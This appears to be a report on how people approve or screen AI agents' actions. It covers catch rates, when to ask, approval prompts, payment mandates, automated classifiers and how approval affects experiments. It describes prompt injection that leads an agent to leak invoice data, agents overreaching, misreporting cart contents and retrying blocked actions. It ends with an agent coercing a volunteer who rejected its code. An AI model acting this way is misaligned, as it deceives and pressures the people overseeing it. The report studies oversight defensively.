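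Knowledge of the subject seemed to help. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects, compared with 17% for beginners, although these groups had only seven and six members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they resolved the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8). Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code, so the comparison doesn't show that slower reviewers notice more.

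A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive.

The 39% average depends heavily on the defects the researchers chose, since the rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. The participants were also reviewing finished code they could run as often as they liked, whereas an organiser can't try out an email before she sends it. She can still make the same kind of mistake if she checks the spelling of the speaker's name and tests the link to the map but misses that the room is booked for another event that evening.

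### Oversight on manipulative websites

Dark patterns are designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box to share their data. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether human oversight protects an agent from them. The researchers built 16 imitation websites with one dark pattern each. Twenty-two people did eight of the tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing the other eight. They could object by pausing the recording or skipping the task. The researchers counted letting the video run as approval.

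People overseeing Operator avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone on ten of the websites, equally often on four and less often on two. The paper's text reports an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but the published rates don't support that count. The largest gain was for preselected choices, which 33% of people working alone avoided, compared with 80% of those overseeing the agent. Each of these percentages is based on about 11 people.

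Much of the protection probably came from Operator. In an earlier part of the study, when it worked without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. With human oversight, avoidance was about 91% or higher for those 11 and ranged from 25% to 82% for the other five. If the recorded runs went the same way, Operator handed the decision to people in the cases where they did worst. People overseeing Operator still did better than people working alone in four of those five tasks.

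The recordings also led several participants to examine only the product the agent had picked. One said the agent had clicked on an item and "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen participants said they had to guess why the agent had made its choices. Tang and colleagues warn that confirmations become "blind approvals" if people can't see what the agent inspected and which options it considered.

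### Comparing the catch rates

Yan's participants who had to approve every action had a catch rate of 59.6%, more than four times the 13.6% that Anthropic found for dangerous commands. The gap is surprising, because a clearly dangerous command should be easier to refuse than travel insurance. Fatigue during the session can't explain the gap, because the testers' refusal rate was low from the start.

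Clear prompts may explain why people refuse. Anyone can understand "Read your private messages", while a command can be obscure even to a programmer. But clarity alone doesn't produce refusals, because the proposal to call the airport was clear and 30 of 34 people approved it.

The share of bad actions also differed. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, while Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in a whole session, so the prevalence effect may have played a part. However, Yan's results show no sign of it. With automated review, seven of the ten prompts concerned overreach, yet participants blocked slightly less overreach than those who saw all 18 actions. The effect might still appear at the much lower shares common in real use.

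The domain may matter as well. Most people know what they want from a trip and have opinions about their bank records, but Anthropic's testers were working on code that wasn't theirs. The testers also had a programming task to finish, while Yan's participants only had to decide. Parasuraman and Manzey expect complacency when people have competing work.

The two studies differ in all these respects at once, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributes. Separating the effects would take an experiment that gives similar people the same action but varies the wording, the share of bad actions, and whether people have other work to do.

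An organiser's prompts resemble Yan's in wording and subject matter. However, her agent will probably propose actions that overreach less often than seven times in 18, and she will be answering between other jobs. She may therefore catch less than 59.6% of them, although having her own group's money at stake could lead her to catch more. Either way, she will probably approve a polite extra, such as an offer to ring the speaker's office to confirm the time.

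## Deciding which actions need approval

A research group has to choose which of an agent's actions need the organiser's approval, because she may soon stop reading the prompts if she has to approve every step, but can't stop anything if she never gets a prompt. The choice depends partly on how often she refuses the bad actions she sees.

### What a question is worth

Let p be the chance that an action is bad, h the harm it would then do, and c the reviewer's catch rate. If the agent acts without asking, the expected harm is p × h. A prompt prevents the share c of that harm, so the agent should ask when

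p × h × c > cost of review + cost of delay + cost of wrongly refused actions

The costs and the harm have to be measured in the same unit, such as dollars. The costs include wrong refusals. In Yan's study, people who had to approve every action refused 5.9% of the necessary ones.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent's $280 sandwich order contains a serious mistake, such as the wrong day, that would cost the group $500. If the organiser catches 59.6% of bad actions, as Yan's participants did, asking for her approval saves about $15 on average. Reading the order takes $1 of her time and the wait costs $3. If each wrong refusal causes $40 of extra work, that risk adds about $2. The approval prompt is worth sending because its total cost of about $6 is less than the $15 it saves.

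With the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the same prompt saves only $3.40, less than the $4 cost of reading and waiting. But the order's expected harm is still $25. The rule compares only two options, asking and going ahead, so in such a case the group should consider other protections, such as a lower limit on the card.

The group will rarely know p, the agent's error rate. OpenAI's early trial found five serious errors in 100 prompts, which gives a rough figure for one model from 2025. A pilot would give a better figure for the group's own agent, but even after 20 good orders in a row, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

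It is harder to put a monetary value on harm to people outside the group. If an email gives a speaker the wrong date, the speaker wastes an evening, and an approval rule based only on the group's money would not account for that.

How much a delay matters depends on what else the agent can do while it waits. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that lack some information they need and share one person to ask. The model separately penalizes interrupting the person, the time the answer takes and every period a task stays unfinished. An agent with other work left can be better off asking early, because the person may answer while it does that work. The event agent could ask how many guests are vegetarian and design the invitation while it waits. This is compatible with OpenAI's advice not to ask early, which concerns approval for actions whose details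 aren't settled yet.

When several agents wait for the same person, which question the person should answer first depends on all the others in the queue. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no ranking that scores each task separately is optimal. Their policy estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases, its average loss was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly, which is reasonable for a question about who is vegetarian but too optimistic for approvals.

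### Act, ask or do nothing

The asking rule is a simple relative of an account from 1999, when Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described a program called LookOut. LookOut reads each email the user opens and estimates the probability that she wants to schedule an appointment. It then does nothing, asks her, or opens the calendar and fills in the details, whichever has the highest expected utility. If q is the probability that the user wants the action, then

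expected utility of acting = q × u(act, wanted) + (1 − q) × u(act, unwanted)

where u is the value of each outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form. Acting without being asked to is usually worse than an unnecessary question, while a question about a wanted action is slightly worse than simply doing it. This produces two thresholds. Below the lower one, the program does nothing; between them, it asks; and above the upper one, it acts.

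Suppose the event agent is considering a photographer, with these illustrative values:

| | Group wants a photographer | Group doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Book | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The agent should do nothing if the probability that the group wants a photographer is below 17%, ask if it is between 17% and 89%, and book one if it is above 89%.

These values assume that the organiser turns down a photographer she doesn't want. If she does so only 59.6% of the time and otherwise lets the booking go ahead, the value of asking when she doesn't want the photographer falls from 0.8 to about 0.48. Asking is then best only when the chance that she wants the photographer is between 46% and 83%. Because asking is less useful, the agent should not book in many cases where it would previously have asked, and should book without asking in a few others.

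Horvitz also recommends doing less when the user's goal is uncertain. If LookOut can't identify the day of a meeting, it shows the whole week instead of guessing. Similarly, an agent that isn't sure whether to write to the speaker can save a draft for the organiser to review when she likes.

### Rules that don't rely on the agent's judgement

LookOut's thresholds work only if its probabilities are roughly right. *SEAM* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, found that agents can fail even when they have the relevant information. In three of its settings, the agent had to pass a page containing the fact that made the action harmful. An agent running on a DeepSeek model received that page in every run, yet it confirmed the harmful action in 39% to 87% of runs. The study concludes that agents often recognise harm but don't act on that recognition. Such an agent may also fail to ask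 for approval if it decides when to ask.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a fixed rule that relies less on the agent. It calls for a person if any of three conditions holds:

- the estimated chance of success is below a threshold
- the action is irreversible
- the cost is above the agent's spending limit

The first condition may depend on the model's own confidence, but software can check the other two by reading a price or detecting a call to an email tool. Any one condition is enough to require approval, so the other two still apply when the agent is overconfident.

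A fixed rule is cruder than the expected-harm rule. It sends the reviewer every irreversible action, even a two-line reply telling a caterer the room number. It can also miss small purchases that add up, since an agent with a limit of $50 per purchase could place ten $40 orders without approval. The group can prevent this by also limiting total spending.

Some actions are better blocked without asking anyone, because nobody should approve them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes a gate that sorts actions by reversibility and potential damage. The gate blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends everything else to a person. The event group might forbid the agent from signing contracts and allow it to search and write drafts. If the agent tries to sign up for a ticketing service that nobody had thought of, the request goes to the organiser by default.

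### How much protection a prompt gives

The share of bad actions that sign-off stops is the ask rate multiplied by the catch rate. The table combines OpenAI's ask rates for two versions of Operator with the catch rates of Anthropic's testers, who saw dangerous commands, and Yan's participants, who saw overreach.

| Ask rate | With a 13.6% catch rate | With a 59.6% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 92% (first Operator) | 13% | 55% |
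| 94% (Operator with o3) | 13% | 56% |
| 100% (enforced gate) | 14% | 60% |

Nobody measured both rates on the same agent and reviewers, so these products show a possible range and don't predict any real system's result. They also hold only if the agent asks for approval as reliably for bad actions as for others.

The choice of reviewer matters far more here than how often the agent asks. Replacing the first Operator's behaviour with a perfect gate adds about one percentage point of protection if the reviewer catches 13.6%, while moving from the worse catch rate to the better one adds 42 points. A gate is still valuable because an agent that asks 92% of the time on average might never ask about one type of action.

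If all mistakes count equally, even an agent that always asks for approval can't achieve OpenAI's claimed 90% reduction in risk at either catch rate.

### Reviewing 20 actions instead of 200

Asking for approval less often can stop more bad actions if repeated prompts wear down the reviewer. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, of which four are harmful, one in each block of 50. Suppose also that the organiser catches harmful actions at the same rates as Anthropic's testers, 17% during the first 50 prompts and 5% afterwards.

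If the reviewer checks all 200 actions, she has a 17% chance of catching one of the four harmful ones and a 5% chance of catching each of the other three, so she catches 0.17 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.32 on average. If a rule selects 20 actions for her, including three of the harmful ones, and she has a 17% chance of catching each of those, she catches 3 × 0.17 = 0.51 on average. She catches more harmful actions with a tenth of the prompts, but about three and a half of the four still go through.

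The advantage depends on how well the rule picks out harmful actions. If the 20 include two harmful actions, she catches an average of 0.34, barely more than if she reviewed everything. A random 20 would include only 0.4 harmful actions on average, and she would catch 0.07. The count also treats all harmful actions as equally bad, and the one that the rule leaves out is certain to go through. If that one is an email to 900 people, the extra catches may not make up for it.

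The comparison also assumes that the prompts caused the fall from 17% to 5%. If the organiser kept catching 17% throughout, she would stop 0.68 harmful actions by reviewing all 200, more than she would with the selection. She would stop more with the selection only if her later catch rate were below about 11%.

A shorter list also gives the organiser more time for each decision. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per decision, and at that pace 200 prompts take roughly 26 minutes. In the same time, she could give 20 prompts well over a minute each. She would also refuse fewer harmless actions by mistake. At the 5.9% rate, she would block about 12 of the 196 harmless actions if she reviewed everything, but only one if she reviewed the selection.

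### Checkpoints in a long task

The asking rule applies to each action separately, but agents often make a mistake early and build on it. If the event agent misreads the date on Monday, it may choose a caterer who is free on the wrong evening, fill the cart and design an invitation before anyone checks its work.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as planning a trip and editing an image. Most followed the same cycle. They first checked whether the final screen matched what they had wanted. If it didn't, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first wrong one, corrected it and waited while the agent redid the rest.

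The researchers turned this cycle into a model that chooses when to check. An early check costs time even if all is well, but a late one can leave more steps to inspect and redo. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j. The expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m − 1)]

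- P(i, j) is the chance that all the steps from i + 1 to j are right.
- F(m) is the chance that step m is the first wrong one, and the sum runs over every m from i + 1 to j.
- V(j) is the expected time left after verified step j if all later checks come at the best points. After the last step has passed its check, it is zero.

Every check takes the user time. If the steps are right, she continues from step j. If one is wrong, she inspects the steps up to the first error and explains the correction, and the agent redoes the work from there. The model then counts the remaining time from the last step before the error. A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest expected time.

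Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, which the agent gets right with probabilities of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Each check, inspection and redone step takes one unit of time. The model leaves out the time spent explaining corrections, because the user has to correct every error no matter when she finds it.

Once the user has verified the third step, checking the last two together is better than checking each one, because both are fairly reliable. If she checks only at the end, there is a 72% chance that both steps are right and she finishes after one unit. Otherwise, finding and redoing the error takes three more units, and some work may still need checking after that. The expected total is about 2.4 units, compared with 3.1 if she also checks after the fourth step.

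Starting from the first verified step, the published schedule has checks after the second, third and fifth steps, so checks are more frequent where the agent is less reliable. The exact points are somewhat uncertain, because solving the published equation with the same figures gives checks after only the third and fifth steps.

### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Everyone used both schedules in all three settings, with the error at the same point each time.

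The scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. Participants spent more time confirming but less time diagnosing and redoing. Each confirmation was also 38% shorter because participants only had to consider the most recent steps.

Scheduled checks cut the time by about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, but added 4.5% for late ones. This favours checking the date and number of guests before the event agent starts comparing caterers.

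The test gives little evidence of how often a reviewer would miss a rare mistake, because six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so people had good reason to look for one. The model also assumes that users recognise an error whenever they check. In the earlier study with eight people, however, participants failed to identify an error in five of 40 trials, even though they had come to check the agents' work.

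### Actions that nobody can redo

The model minimises time and assumes that the agent can redo its mistakes. This works for a shopping cart or an image, but resending an email doesn't take it back from the wrong person, and paying for a second order doesn't recover the money spent on a non-refundable first one.

This limit matters more as agents improve. In a simulated 16-step task, the model put checks after nearly every step when the agent was right 70% of the time or less, but only one at the end when it was right 99% of the time. If step 12 sends the invitations, that check comes four steps later, too late to stop them.

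A higher cost for redoing the email wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the model only includes checks on steps the agent has already carried out. A check after the email is sent comes too late. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that agents can lose money, email the wrong person or permanently delete a file. They suggest that future work explore mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

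A group can combine such checks with the time-saving schedule by separating preparation from action. For example, the agent drafts an invitation in one step and sends it in another, and the system blocks sending until the organiser has approved the final text and the list of recipients. The agent can revise the draft as often as necessary before then. For a non-refundable order, the agent can fill the cart, but the system should block payment until the organiser approves.

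## Ways to make each approval count

Once a research group has decided which actions need sign-off, it can still help the organiser catch a larger share of bad actions. A better approval prompt helps her judge each action, and software can ensure that the agent does only what she approved. The group can also give her time to cancel an action, bring in other reviewers or have a program check the actions.

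### Showing what the action will do

The prompt for the catering order could replace a product code and a quantity with the caterer's name, 30 sandwiches, delivery on Thursday at six, a total of $280 including fees, and no refunds after Wednesday noon. The organiser can compare this with what she wanted without looking anything up. For an email, she needs the full text, the attachments and every recipient, including the people behind a group address.

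In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions that an agent proposed. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents and procurement, which are closer to an event organiser's work than coding is. Each person made 12 decisions using one of four kinds of prompt, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions. People who saw a short description approved 55.0% of the requests that broke instructions. People who also saw the exact details, such as the file and its recipient, approved 43.3% and took seven seconds longer per decision.

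The details in an approval request should come from the shop or the email software, because the agent's own account may be wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use Microsoft's web agent Magentic-UI (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*). One participant was adding a pizza to an online cart and decided to order garlic puffs and fries too. The agent's log listed three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Operator made a similar mistake with the price of Fowler's eggs.

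Accurate details do less to prevent overreach. Many of Yan's participants approved the lounge pass even though they saw its price. A prompt that also quotes the organiser's original request would at least remind her that she never mentioned a photographer.

### Showing what led up to it

Some bad actions look harmless unless the reviewer knows about earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the report contains the rows she said not to send.

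The researchers designed a prompt for such cases, which they call the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quotes the user's restriction, shows where the attachment came from and states the combined effect in one place: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." It leaves the reviewer to judge whether this breaks the rule. Another group saw the same facts as a chronological log, so the researchers could separate the benefit of having the facts from the benefit of organising them.

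| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Any extra gain from the ledger is uncertain, because the adjusted results are compatible with anything from 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more. The ledger also made no difference when the problem depended on a chain of earlier steps, with people approving 7 of 30 such requests whether they had the ledger or the log. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files.

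The ledger adds little reading time in a small experiment. For forty outbound actions in a month, it would take the organiser about 11 minutes longer in total than short descriptions. However, people using the ledger also refused more legitimate requests, 14.2% compared with 8.3%. Half of the requests in the study were bad, and an organiser whose agent rarely errs may read the ledger less carefully than the study's participants did.

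All the statements participants saw were correct, but in real use, separate monitoring software has to trace where each file came from. The researchers' monitor detected 107 of 120 violations when it had complete records, but with incomplete records it found only 51 of the 80 that depended on earlier steps. If the monitor misses a violation, the reviewer sees a reassuring summary. Hossain and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people notice wrong summaries, but they suggest doing so.

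The monitor also worked without a reviewer. When it blocked every action it classified as a violation or couldn't assess, one agent's harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs. Harmless tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. The agents were small models facing scripted attacks, so the result may not carry over to a stronger agent.

A group could build a much simpler version for its event. The approval prompt for the speaker's travel booking could list everything the agent has already promised her, including the fee.

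An agent also makes decisions that it never proposes to anyone, such as ordering 22 sandwiches because eight guests haven't replied. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can pick out such decisions for the user to check. Their method, which groups the evidence of what the agent did and links it to its source, improved the results for most of the eight models they tried. But in real programming sessions where users had later objected to a decision, the best model scored only 0.518 out of 1 for identifying it. An organiser who relied on a list made this way would miss many of the decisions she might want to change.

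### Approving a plan as well as the actions

In Magentic-UI, the user can edit the agent's plan before it starts and take over the browser at any time. It also has action guards, which are approval prompts before steps that are hard to undo. The organiser has her best chance to notice a photographer when she reviews the plan, because she can compare the whole job with what she asked for. Claude Code users seem to make some use of that chance, since they reject plans far more often than single commands.

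A plan can't show errors that happen later. "Order food for thirty people" may be the right plan, but the agent can still pick the wrong evening. In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people had all of Magentic-UI's controls and still got wrong results in 10 of 12 attempts to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. They also failed in 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes and 1 of 9 attempts to fill the pizza cart. Participants sometimes changed their minds about what counted as correct while the agent worked, so a plan may no longer describe what the organiser wants a few days later.

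The researchers then tried to make the agent's work easier to check. In a comparison of three summaries, people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a summary of the task's requirements. The final design, which showed the requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. When people missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right with the new design than with the older display.

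Each study had only 12 participants, so a modest improvement in accuracy could have gone unnoticed. The greater confidence is still worrying. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably. An organiser may likewise approve a wrong payment because the plan behind it was sensible. She therefore needs to check the plan for things she didn't ask for, and then check the date, quantity and price before approving the payment.

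### Tying the approval to one cart or message

An approval protects nobody if the agent can change the order afterwards. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, addresses this for purchases. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, is described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*. If the organiser is present, a purchase works as follows:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the caterer's system returns a digitally signed record of it.
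2. A screen that doesn't depend on a language model shows the organiser the cart and the payment.
3. If she agrees, her approval produces two signed permissions, called mandates. The checkout mandate tells the caterer that she approved the cart, and the payment mandate tells the payment companies that she agreed to pay for it.
4. Both mandates contain a hash of the cart, a short code calculated from its contents. The caterer calculates the code again and must reject the order if it doesn't match.

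If the agent changes 30 sandwiches to 300 after the organiser approves, the order fails because the codes no longer match. But the mandates are valid if the cart already contained 300 sandwiches when she approved it and she didn't notice. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, conclude that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase is what the user wanted if somebody has manipulated the information behind it.

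AP2 also has a mode for when the user is absent. She approves only constraints, such as a caterer, a delivery time and a limit of $300, and the agent later signs for any cart that meets them. The caterer and the payment companies also check that the cart meets the constraints. However, she never sees the final cart, and the constraints are a kind of standing rule. Standing rules worked less well than individual approvals in Yan's experiment. The specification recommends that such permissions expire as soon as the task allows.

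A group can't count on its caterer to support AP2. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public system to test and had to build their own. Google announced the protocol's transfer to an industry association in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. The alliance is now developing specifications for agent purchases, starting from AP2 and a contribution by Mastercard.

The AP2 specification notes that an ordinary online checkout can often serve the same purpose when the person is present. If the organiser enters the card number herself, the agent cannot change the order before she pays.

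The same principle works for email. The group's software can store a hash of the approved text, recipients and attachments, and refuse to send anything that differs. This check can't detect changes the agent makes to a linked document after the organiser has read it, so an attachment is safer than a link.

### Leaving time to cancel

A cancellation window lets an agent act first and gives a person time to undo the action. With Amazon's Auto Buy feature, for example, a shopper chooses a product and a target price, and the company's shopping assistant orders the product if its price falls to that target. Modern Retail's *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you* quotes fine print that gives users 24 hours to cancel before the order ships. Techlicious attributes the same period to Amazon's FAQ.

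The shopper has already approved the product and price, so the cancellation window mostly helps if something has changed since. That can easily happen, because a request stays active for up to six months, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts*. The order uses her default card and address, and she may have moved. Amazon notifies her of the purchase, but the order ships if she misses the notification. An approval prompt is safer in this respect, as long as the software holds the action until she answers.

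The right length for an approval window depends on both the seller and the reviewer. Twenty-four hours is too long if the caterer starts making the sandwiches the next morning. One hour would suit the caterer, but an organiser who checks her messages once a day would often see the order too late.

Preparing a purchase without completing it avoids this problem. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) describes another Amazon feature that can add items to a cart on a schedule for the customer to review before checkout. The research group's filled carts and draft emails would work the same way.

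Delaying emails lets the organiser cancel them before they reach anyone. She can also review a day's messages together. Fifty thank-you notes to strangers look more obviously like a campaign in one outbox than in fifty separate approval prompts. However, she may be tempted to release them all at once.

### Adding reviewers and testing them

A second person can catch what the organiser misses, but only if they make different mistakes. If two people judged each action separately and either could refuse it, Yan's catch rate of 59.6% implies that they would stop about 84% of overreach, provided their mistakes were unrelated. But people tend to approve the same things, and using the approval rate for each of Yan's seven extra actions lowers the estimate to about 80%. The pair would still approve the call to the airport more than three-quarters of the time. They would also wrongly refuse more of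 the necessary actions, as much as 11% compared with 5.9% for one person.

A second reviewer will probably add more if they know something the first doesn't. In Project Vend, a colleague stopped the onion contract because they knew about the onion law. The second reviewer should also decide before seeing the first reviewer's answer, since they may look less closely if they know the organiser has already approved.

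Rotation limits the number of prompts that one person answers. In the earlier example with 200 actions, four reviewers who each saw 50 would stop 0.68 harmful actions on average instead of 0.32, provided the prompts caused the decline in attention. Rotation does not reduce the prevalence effect, because harmful actions are just as rare for each new reviewer. A reviewer who takes over partway through an experiment also needs a list of what the agent has already promised.

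The group can test whether any of these measures work by planting harmless test items. For example, its software can show the organiser a fake order for 300 sandwiches, record her answer and discard the order whatever she decides. Anthropic's planted command took the place of a real prompt, but a separate fake order is more practical in a live experiment because no real purchase has to wait for the answer. The software must keep the fake order and any refusal out of the agent's conversation, or the agent may react to them.

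A small experiment can't easily include enough test items to measure the organiser's catch rate precisely. If she refuses six of ten, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and if she refuses 24 of 40, it could still be anywhere from 43% to 75%. Adding forty fake actions to a month with forty real ones would also make half of her prompts bad, which would probably make her much more alert than usual. A group that runs several events could instead plant a few items in each and combine the results.

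The test items should include plausible overreach as well as obvious mistakes, so that the organiser doesn't learn to look only for wrong quantities. She should know in advance that tests will happen, but not when.

### Having software screen the actions

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's approval prompts with a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each action. According to Anthropic, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't sway the classifier, and text planted on a web page doesn't reach it directly. A quick check stops any suspicious action, and a slower check then decides whether to allow it.

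The classifier treats everything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised unless the user has allowed it. When an agent oversteps, people often fail to compare what it chose with what the user allowed. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 8% and 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

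In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat approval of an earlier, similar action as permission for the next one. The same error could let an agent write to someone else after its organiser had approved one invitation.

The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. Anthropic reports that people refused only six of the commands the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have stopped 943. An organiser who reviews her own event should catch more of what the classifier misses, because she knows things that the agent's instructions leave out. Wang and colleagues argue that no model can supply this missing information, however capable it is.

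Anthropic also paid for outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic harmful actions, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried prompt injection 720 times on three Claude models in auto mode, and no attempt succeeded. That is weak evidence for the classifier, since on average only 0.09% of attacks worked on Anthropic's latest models without it. The same tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about automated screening. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic review.

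Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious unrequested harm was less common in auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). But auto mode could still have more flagged harm per session overall if the systems flagged its sessions more often. For example, if they flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, the flagged sessions with serious harm would number 63 per million manual sessions and 72 per million auto mode sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their projects and in how careful they were.

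When the classifier blocks an action, Claude normally looks for another way to do the task. A person takes over approvals only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. An agent could therefore attempt several harmful actions without the organiser hearing of it, which makes the proposal log more important.

The group could instead send her every action that the classifier blocks. She would get few prompts, many of them for actions worth refusing, and could approve any harmless ones. Reviewing only what the classifier let through would be harder. If four of 200 actions were harmful and the classifier missed 17% of harmful actions, an average of less than one would remain among the nearly 200 she reviewed. The prevalence effect suggests that she would probably overlook a harmful action that got through.

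Anthropic scheduled the switch to auto mode for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, in most Claude apps, for the week after 22 October 2026.

The company's advice to review high-stakes infrastructure changes by hand would suit a live experiment too. Even with automated screening, a person should approve any non-refundable payment and any email to hundreds of strangers.

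## What approval does to an experiment's results

When a person approves an agent's actions, the experiment measures the agent and the reviewer together. Approval is part of what Zhu and Cai call the harness. An organiser who refuses a bad order changes both what the agent can do and what it is told. If the group then reports that its agent ran the event without a serious mistake, the organiser deserves some of the credit.

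Approval can change the results in five ways. Researchers never see the consequences of refused actions, a refusal changes what the agent does next, and waiting for answers slows the run. A human proxy may fix the agent's mistakes, and an agent that knows someone will review its actions may behave differently from the start. Researchers can use good records to partly correct for refusals, delays and fixes, but not to learn what the agent would have proposed if it hadn't expected a reviewer.

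### Harm that never happened

Suppose the research group runs its event 40 times, each time with a fresh copy of the agent. In each of ten runs, the agent proposes one bad purchase, such as 300 sandwiches for 30 guests. The organiser refuses six and approves four. The rate of completed harm is 10% (4 of 40), while the rate of proposed harm is 25% (10 of 40).

The 10% rate of completed harm depends on both the agent and the organiser. A more attentive organiser could have reduced it to zero with the same agent. The rate is also a poor basis for comparing models. If a second model proposes a bad purchase in five of 40 runs and its reviewer refuses one, four go through and its rate is also 10%. The two models look equally safe, although the first proposes twice as many bad purchases.

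The 25% better reflects the agent's own behaviour, but it doesn't measure how often harm would have occurred without the organiser, since the agent might have cancelled some of the orders itself. With only 40 runs, the true rate of proposals could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 40%.

Refusals also limit what testers learn about the worst outcomes. Before releasing Operator, OpenAI told its internal testers to step in before the model caused any real-world harm and advised outside testers to avoid tasks that could cause such harm. Some outside testers built mock websites and mailboxes instead. OpenAI acknowledges that their findings may not cover the worst real-world risks.

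### What an agent does after a refusal

Agents often retry a blocked action. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested software that blocks tool calls forbidden by a fixed policy. When the software gave no reasons, one small model made 271 blocked attempts at 141 distinct actions. When it gave reasons, the model made 144 blocked attempts at 104 actions. Across all the models tested, giving reasons raised the share of blocked actions that the agent later completed properly (for instance, by first obtaining a missing confirmation) from 5.5% to 9.1%.

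*MetaPermit* (2026) compared explained, generic and silent refusals in 70 cases with a single model, and also found that explanations helped the agent recover. After a first refusal that said only "Tool call denied", the agent was refused again in 70% of cases. An organiser who explains her refusals is therefore running a somewhat different experiment from one who only presses "no", even if both refuse the same actions.

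The effect also depends on the model. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents questions that their search tool couldn't answer. When the tool refused instead of returning irrelevant passages, three agents said they didn't know 83.7% of the time, up from 24.4%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the rate rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. The same human reviewer could plausibly redirect one model and barely affect another, though the paper tested refusals by a search tool, not by a person.

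Sometimes an agent acts against the person who refused approval. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a volunteer rejected code that an OpenClaw agent had submitted to a public software project. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to coerce them into reversing the decision.

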